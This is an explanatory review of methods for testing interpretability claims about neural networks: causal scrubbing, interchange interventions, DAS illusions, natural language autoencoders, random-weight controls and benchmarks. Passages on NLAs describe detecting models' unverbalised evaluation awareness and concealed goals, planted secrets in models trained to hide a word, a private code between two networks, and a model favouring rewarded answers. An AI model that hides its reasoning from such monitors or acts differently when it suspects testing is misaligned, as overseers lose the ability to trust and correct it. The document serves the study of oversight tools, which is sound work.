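In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and predict a new answer. In causal scrubbing, they instead change everything that is irrelevant under their hypothesis and predict that the answer will stay the same. Brinkmann and colleagues used this test on their tree-climbing network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

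Suppose we hypothesize that one location holds only a + b and another holds only c. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace the first location's activation with the one from (3, 0, 8), because 3 + 0 is also 3. We can replace the second location's activation with the one from (9, 4, 3), because its last number is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If the first location really holds b + c and the second holds a, it outputs 8 + 9 = 17. The hypothesis would also fail this test if the first location held a + b together with something else the network needs.

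*Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes, describes a test on a small two-layer model that had learned to continue repeated sequences. The researchers' first hypothesis about how the model did this preserved only 35% of its performance. After they revised the hypothesis, for instance by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it preserved 86%. Without these scores, it would have been hard to tell how incomplete the first hypothesis was.

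Causal scrubbing can also give a perfect score to a hypothesis that explains nothing. Under the hypothesis that everything in the network matters, we can't replace anything, so the network keeps 100% of its performance. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis allows us to replace.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

These tests would identify a network's algorithm if only one algorithm could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

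They searched in two ways. First, they deleted parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that agreed with the observed activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

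As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so the 159 matches represent fewer than 159 distinct algorithms. The first search runs each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and accepts any interpretation that agrees with the resulting activations, without intervening on the proposed steps. The task also supplies little evidence because, apart from some random noise, XOR has only four inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Still, none of these objections undermines the finding that two different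 algorithms both reached 100%.

Harder tasks may allow fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, because the same neurons had to do more. A language model does a vast number of things with the same weights, which is some reason to hope that fewer explanations will fit it. But it also has far more neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

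### A map that can match anything

DAS assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in activation space, so that a rotation is enough to separate them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. It allows any reversible map between activations and variables, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five conditions:

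1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The parts of the network can be arranged in the same order as the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are all plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce nearly any output.

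The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why the theorem holds. By the second condition, only the input (1, 2, 3) produces its activation, so a complicated enough map can assign that activation the value "a + b = 3". When we replace the 3 with 9, the value from the source, the map has to turn the result back into an activation. By the third condition, some activation makes the network output 12, and the map can return that one. A different map can assign the original activation the value "b + c = 5" and, when we swap in the source's value of b + c, return an activation that makes the network output 13. Both algorithms pass because the maps do the arithmetic.

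Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice by training them. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. IIA dropped in the third layer of a trained network when the map was linear, which earlier researchers could take as a sign of where the network stored each comparison. The drop disappeared with a non-linear map. The most complex map still reached more than 80% IIA in networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all, compared with about 50% for guessing.

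They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. Only the two larger models learned to name the right person, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because an untrained model doesn't meet its fifth condition. They are hard to explain unless the map itself learned the task.

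The maps could not make every hypothesis fit. The hypothesis that the network stores the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map, because the vector seemed to be present in the activations.

### A route that is normally silent

Restricting the map to straight directions avoids Sutter and colleagues' theorem. But it doesn't guarantee that a successful swap has found a variable the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden neurons:

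h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so the third alone determines the output. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron, changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had swapped the third neuron. The swap carried the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron into the second, which is normally zero. Grant and colleagues' example with the inactive third unit is similar.

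Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a language model by using DAS on GPT-2 small. They looked for a variable encoding which of two names came first in the sentence, and searched only the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. An MLP's neurons are a likely place for the problem because they outnumber the MLP's outputs. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. The researchers call these dimensions disconnected.

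The first column of numbers below shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell on average, as a share of the original preference. At 100%, the model prefers neither name. The second column of numbers shows the share of swaps that changed the model's answer.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
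| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the "disconnected" part of the direction, which can't influence the output by itself. Swapping the entire activation, which includes the direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means invisible to the three attention heads that copy the name, every version of the swap worked. We should expect this result from a real variable. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because nothing computed earlier at that position can bypass it.

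They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one in a trained MLP is poor evidence of what that MLP does.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such directions are part of how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions would reject good directions too. In the copying network, the third neuron is plainly the right place to look. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this neuron.

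This calculation is less damaging than it looks because it leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, the swap gives 5 again, and the third neuron passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same vector. The test can't distinguish the two in a network with a single output number, so the example doesn't settle the dispute for either side.

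Wu and colleagues also point out that if we rotate the axes so that the misleading direction becomes one of them, we can describe the copying network as computing x − x + x. The direction then carries one of two copies of x that add to the output, and a third term cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this description for the small example. For GPT-2, it would imply that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly, which they think is unlikely.

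The criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues think an IIA of 4.2%, on a task GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, looks like a failure to find anything. They report an IIA of about 85% for Alpaca, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. The fall in preference can also mislead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model behaves as before. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Their reply is fair for GPT-2, because its preference for the right name is normally strong.

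In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change one fact into another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that training on a single pair only produces a direction that returns the source's answer. This seems right, and it makes the second experiment much weaker than the first, which was tested on new names and sentences.

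The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Neither side would use the MLP direction as evidence that the layer stores the order of the names.

More recent work gives a better way to spot the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that for small changes

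effect of the part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the answer back. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points. In the residual stream, it would be only −17. These are rough figures, since the changes aren't small.

Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a set of grammar tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, though researchers have taken it as a sign that DAS isolates the variable more cleanly. The objective keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the swap has produced the intended one. In fourteen models, the pair trained DAS on the last activation before the output. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect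 of changing the whole input.

Deeper in the networks, ordinary DAS sometimes had an effect where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, much as in the disputed MLP. So Makelov and colleagues' warning holds whether or not we call the result an illusion. A large effect from a trained direction is weak evidence until we know what swapping the whole activation does.

### What the replies recover

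The usual response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Their proof doesn't apply under this restriction, and some evidence suggests the restriction is sensible. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this result intuitively appealing but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves. The restriction could also miss variables that a network stores in a form no linear map can separate.

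A restriction is easier to defend when the map isn't trained on the results of swaps. To replace 21 with another number in Claude's arithmetic, Gurnee and colleagues used the difference between two average activations. This difference wasn't trained to produce the right answer, so it can't have learned to do the sum. Most of the J-lens swaps described earlier weren't trained that way either, so they are less exposed to the alignment-map problem than DAS is, though they can still fit more than one algorithm.

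Testing on new inputs rules out maps that memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low, so the perfect scores on untrained language models had depended on familiar names. But new inputs of the same kind are not enough. The map for comparing vectors scored over 80% on unseen examples in a network that couldn't do the task, and Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction also kept its effect on new names and sentence patterns. It is better to change something the algorithm treats as irrelevant, or to train the map on small numbers and test it on large ones.

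Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always leave a unique match. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that a completely different algorithm should be rejected just because its circuit has one more neuron. Simplicity is more useful for comparing networks. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match it to an algorithm. If a simple map works on the trained model and fails on an untrained copy, the map probably relies on something the model learned in training. But nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

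A stricter standard would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving in this direction, and causal scrubbing already requires this in part. The stricter standard would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, which passed only because the experimenters had deleted everything else. It can't be used to choose between two algorithms that the network really runs side by side.

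The remaining option is to accept several descriptions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithms they look for as faithful simplifications, and a network can have more than one. "It adds three numbers" and "it adds the first two, then the third" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. Wu and colleagues expect that a complex network will usually have several correct abstractions. Any of them may be enough for predicting or steering a model.

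Accepting two descriptions is harder to justify when they disagree about whether the model used a particular step. "It computes a + b first" and "it computes b + c first" can both be true only if the network does both. Otherwise, some swap will produce 12 where one of the descriptions predicts 13, and researchers should look for that swap.

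## How can a plausible but false account be caught?

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm precise enough that a test can show it to be false. Many accounts of hidden reasoning are less precise. The most fluent ones come from language models that researchers train to describe another model's activations in prose. If such a description says that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, it is easy to believe whether or not the model took those steps.

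### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, from two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual score is the share of variance explained:

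score = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method is appealing because nobody has to guess in advance what an activation contains. But the training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. The output therefore resembles an account of a model's thinking partly because it imitates Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

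### What a good reconstruction can hide

NLAs make false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, given a passage about Korean history, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

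In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. If the reconstruction depends on a claim, replacing that claim should make the reconstruction worse. In a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, this happened for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although the overall reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0. Paraphrasing the text barely hurt the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so most of the score seems to come from the general subject of the passage. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

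The two copies can also develop a private code. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a merchant sells silk whenever the merchant in a story is angry, and the reconstructor learns to turn "silk" back into anger. The reconstruction is then excellent even though the text is false. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs on invented stories and marketplaces, where the true facts were known exactly. A second reconstructor, trained separately, exposed them. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of the coded claims affected the result, but with the second, only 8 to 23% did, while the true claims kept their effect.

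Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the text into French, and found only small losses. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against the silk code, because a faithful French translation would still mention silk. But Dingeto's networks were small and artificial, so nobody knows how common such codes are in NLAs for large models.

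One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude judge the verbalizer's output and added its verdict to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the output became vague, which is a safe way to avoid errors. When they did it only for the last 50 of 550 training rounds, checkable claims became substantially more accurate and the output only slightly vaguer. But Claude was told to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them, so the method improves the claims that a reader could already verify against the source text.

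Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study by training it to keep chosen facts readable by a simple probe, which can then check the text. In Pythia-160M, an independent probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The method works only for facts chosen beforehand.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better accounts of reasoning either. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to answer mathematics problems immediately and used an NLA to read its activation just before the answer. A judge, given the problem and the answers, looked for a plausible method in the NLA's text. The NLA's score rose early in training and then fell, while its reconstructions kept improving. The scoring was also lenient, because a mention of Vieta's formula could count whether or not Qwen had used it.

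### Identifying a state without explaining it

The most systematic criticism comes from Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a description can be wrong about what an activation does and still allow a reconstructor to reproduce it, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation.

In one example, an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may use only the list of words. If so, we could delete the claim about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. If the explanation does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

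The Dallas example has the same gap. The descriptions "Texas is active here" and "the model derived Texas from Dallas and will use it to find Austin" might lead to almost the same reconstruction, although only the second describes a chain of reasoning. A successful reconstruction therefore supports, at most, the claim that Texas is readable.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof. In each of their case studies, they looked for evidence that didn't depend on the score:

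- On the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit at the line break. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the activation. About half the time, the poem changed as intended.
- When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the text had referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.
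- When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus reported 491. The NLA's text suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph agreed.

The case of the faulty training data is perhaps the most impressive, because the text led to a discovery outside the model, where a search could easily have found nothing. The evidence from the poem is more mixed. Replacing the activation outright, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

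Šekrst and Geld reply that steering shows a state matters without showing that its description is right. Their argument is strongest for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's text suggested such awareness in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. But a state that represented artificial-looking prompts, without any belief about being tested, would change in the same way.

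This seems right. The problem is smaller for a factual intermediate, where researchers can test the description against an exact new answer. It is greatest for concealed goals, which have no such answer and are one of the main reasons for building NLAs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which encourages more confidence than the technical paper does. Šekrst and Geld suggest printing the explanatory claims separately and marking them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

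### Predictions before results

An explanation written after an experiment can fit almost any outcome, so a fairer test is to get a prediction before the experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* with thousands of odd behaviours found in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

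Claude Opus 4.8 then read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

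The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. A reader who sees both mentioned may well infer a causal link that the text doesn't state.

The experiment doesn't show that the readings were false. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also barred interventions, because interventions could have revealed the answer. Their design would still suit hidden chains. One group of people could receive a reconstructed chain and another only the prompt, and both could predict the results of a series of swaps. The results would have to be hard to guess. Anyone who knows American geography can predict that replacing Texas with California should produce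 "Sacramento", so a correct prediction there doesn't depend on the account of the network. Predicting the layer where the swap stops working would be a better test.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

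*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks: researchers should run their whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. If they do this with B random copies, the chance of seeing such a good result without the mechanism is roughly

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

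Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the real network.

The paper's experiments compared probes trained on BERT with probes trained on 100 copies whose weights had been randomly reset. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the trained model beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Random layers evidently preserve enough information about the words for the probe to learn the task itself, a problem that control tasks also address.

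Some findings hold up in the comparison with random layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict a place's location from the initial vectors for its name, with an R² (the share of variation it predicts) of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors already contained.

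Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A feature that is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

For swaps, a partly trained version of the model that can recall both facts but can't yet combine them would be a better control than an untrained network, which can't answer the Dallas question. If a lens shows "Texas" before "Austin" in the partly trained version too, the order isn't evidence of a working chain.

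### Random changes and new prompts

Random interventions are the equivalent control for causal claims. In the Sokoban experiment, random edits sent the player along the long route in more than a quarter of levels. Without that control, a 30% success rate for targeted edits might have been mistaken for good evidence of the causal claim.

The random changes must match the real ones in size, layer and number of attempts. If a random change has a 5% chance of producing the desired answer, an experimenter who tries 20 independent settings and keeps the best has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

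Testing on new prompts, with every setting fixed in advance, catches much the same problem and also shows how narrowly a finding applies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. They edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered Opus with the difference between the edited and original versions. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, such as the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment may correctly explain what Opus did on one prompt without showing much about how Claude treats rewards in general.

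Changing a prompt's wording can refine an explanation as well as refute it. In the coding example, Karvonen and colleagues found that "upper" and "lower" caused the same mistake as "max" and "min", while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was therefore responding to names that suggest a range, not just to "max" and "min".

### One circuit, several scores

Researchers often explain a network's behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly performs a task. To score a circuit, they switch off everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to switch off the other components.

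A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps explain why. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Suppose X is 1 half the time and our proposed circuit contains only A.

| What replaces B | How often circuit A gives the right output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| Its value on a random other input | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |

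The circuit is the same in each row. A looks like a complete explanation when B is set to 0, and by symmetry, B looks like one when A is set to 0. We can show that both matter by setting A to 1 when X is 0. The full network then outputs 1, which an account containing only B fails to predict.

Different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 100% on a full prompt, 60% with only word a, and 10% with only word b. Removing a lowers the probability to 90%, while removing b lowers it to 70%. Word a is the better explanation if we measure how well each word supports the answer alone, but b is better if we measure how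 much the probability falls when each word is removed. The paper doesn't cover circuits, but restoring and corrupting components can also rank them in opposite orders.

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit alone, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. Of the six published circuits they tested, those built into a network by hand met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them only to varying degrees. A discovered circuit can still be useful, but calling it "the circuit for this task" usually overstates what the tests support.

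### Networks with a known answer

Another check is to test a reconstruction method on networks whose mechanism is known. InterpBench is a 2024 collection of small transformers, each trained so that chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm and the other components don't affect the output. Researchers can therefore tell for certain when a method reports the wrong components.

For NLAs, researchers have mostly planted secrets instead of algorithms. They train a model to hint at a word without saying it, then check whether the NLA's text reveals the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models with NLAs trained on the original versions, and the text contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues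 (2026) described the difference between the altered and original models' activations and recovered the word for most models.

These results help to answer the common objection that a verbalizer merely reproduces the text around the activation, because it can't copy a word that the model never wrote. It might still guess the word from the model's hints, so the cleanest place to look is the token just before the reply begins, as Bazzani and Mossing did. They also found that for six of the words, the standard NLA worked better on activations from earlier layers than on those from the layer it was trained on, so reading only one layer can miss a secret that is plainly present in another.

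Tools that uncover planted secrets may not explain ordinary behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an auditing agent with an NLA could discover why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, without seeing its training data. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kinds of tools gave no advantage on behaviours that had arisen naturally. One possible reason is that narrow training makes a planted secret unusually prominent in the activations.

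The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five ordinary trained models. One part ranks methods for finding the important components and connections. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best. The other part ranks methods for finding a variable inside an activation. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than single neurons. Some of DAS's lead is to be expected, because it trains directly on the results of swaps, which the benchmark also uses to score variables.

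None of these tests fully covers the central problem with hidden chains. To test for it, someone could train two networks to answer the same two-step questions, one by working out the intermediate answer and the other by using parallel clues, and give both to researchers without revealing which is which. A method would fail if it found a convincing chain in both networks.

### Who picks the example and writes the label

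Even an honest experiment can mislead if readers see only its successes. Published attribution graphs come largely from the minority of prompts that gave researchers a satisfying picture. The NLA case studies also show selected excerpts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and discount details. This advice is sensible when most details are unreliable, but it also makes it easier for readers to find the theme they expected.

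A researcher who knows that the answer is Austin will naturally label a feature "Texas" even when "the South" or "state governments" would fit it equally well. Testing whether the label predicts where the feature is active may not catch the mistake because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a label can pass that test by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the feature represents. Agreement between graders doesn't show that an account is true either. Two of the NLA researchers agreed with their automatic grader on 97% of 186 texts about evaluation awareness, which shows that it graded the texts as they did, but the texts could still be wrong about Claude.

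The remedies take little effort. Karvonen and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen investigations alongside four hand-picked ones so that readers could compare them. Someone who hasn't seen the prompt can label the features and, ideally, choose between the proposed chain and a rival account written by an equally motivated person.

| How an account can go wrong | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|
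| The text identifies an activation but misdescribes its role | Edit the description, steer with the difference and check for a specific predicted change |
| The verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code | Use a reconstructor trained separately |
| The verbalizer copies or guesses from nearby text | Plant information that the text neither contains nor hints at |
| The method finds the same pattern in any network | Repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights |
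| Any disturbance of that size would change the answer | Make matched random changes, with the same number of attempts |
| The experimenter searched until something worked | Fix the settings and predictions, then use new prompts |
| The account holds for only one wording | Paraphrase the prompt and vary its irrelevant details |
| A circuit's score depends on how the rest is switched off | Report the score for several kinds of ablation |
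| Two different algorithms fit equally well | Find a swap for which they predict different answers |
| The method reports a chain where there is none | Try it on a network built to use parallel clues |
| Readers see only the successes | Publish a random sample and count the failures |
| The expected answer influenced the labels | Have someone label the features without seeing the prompt |
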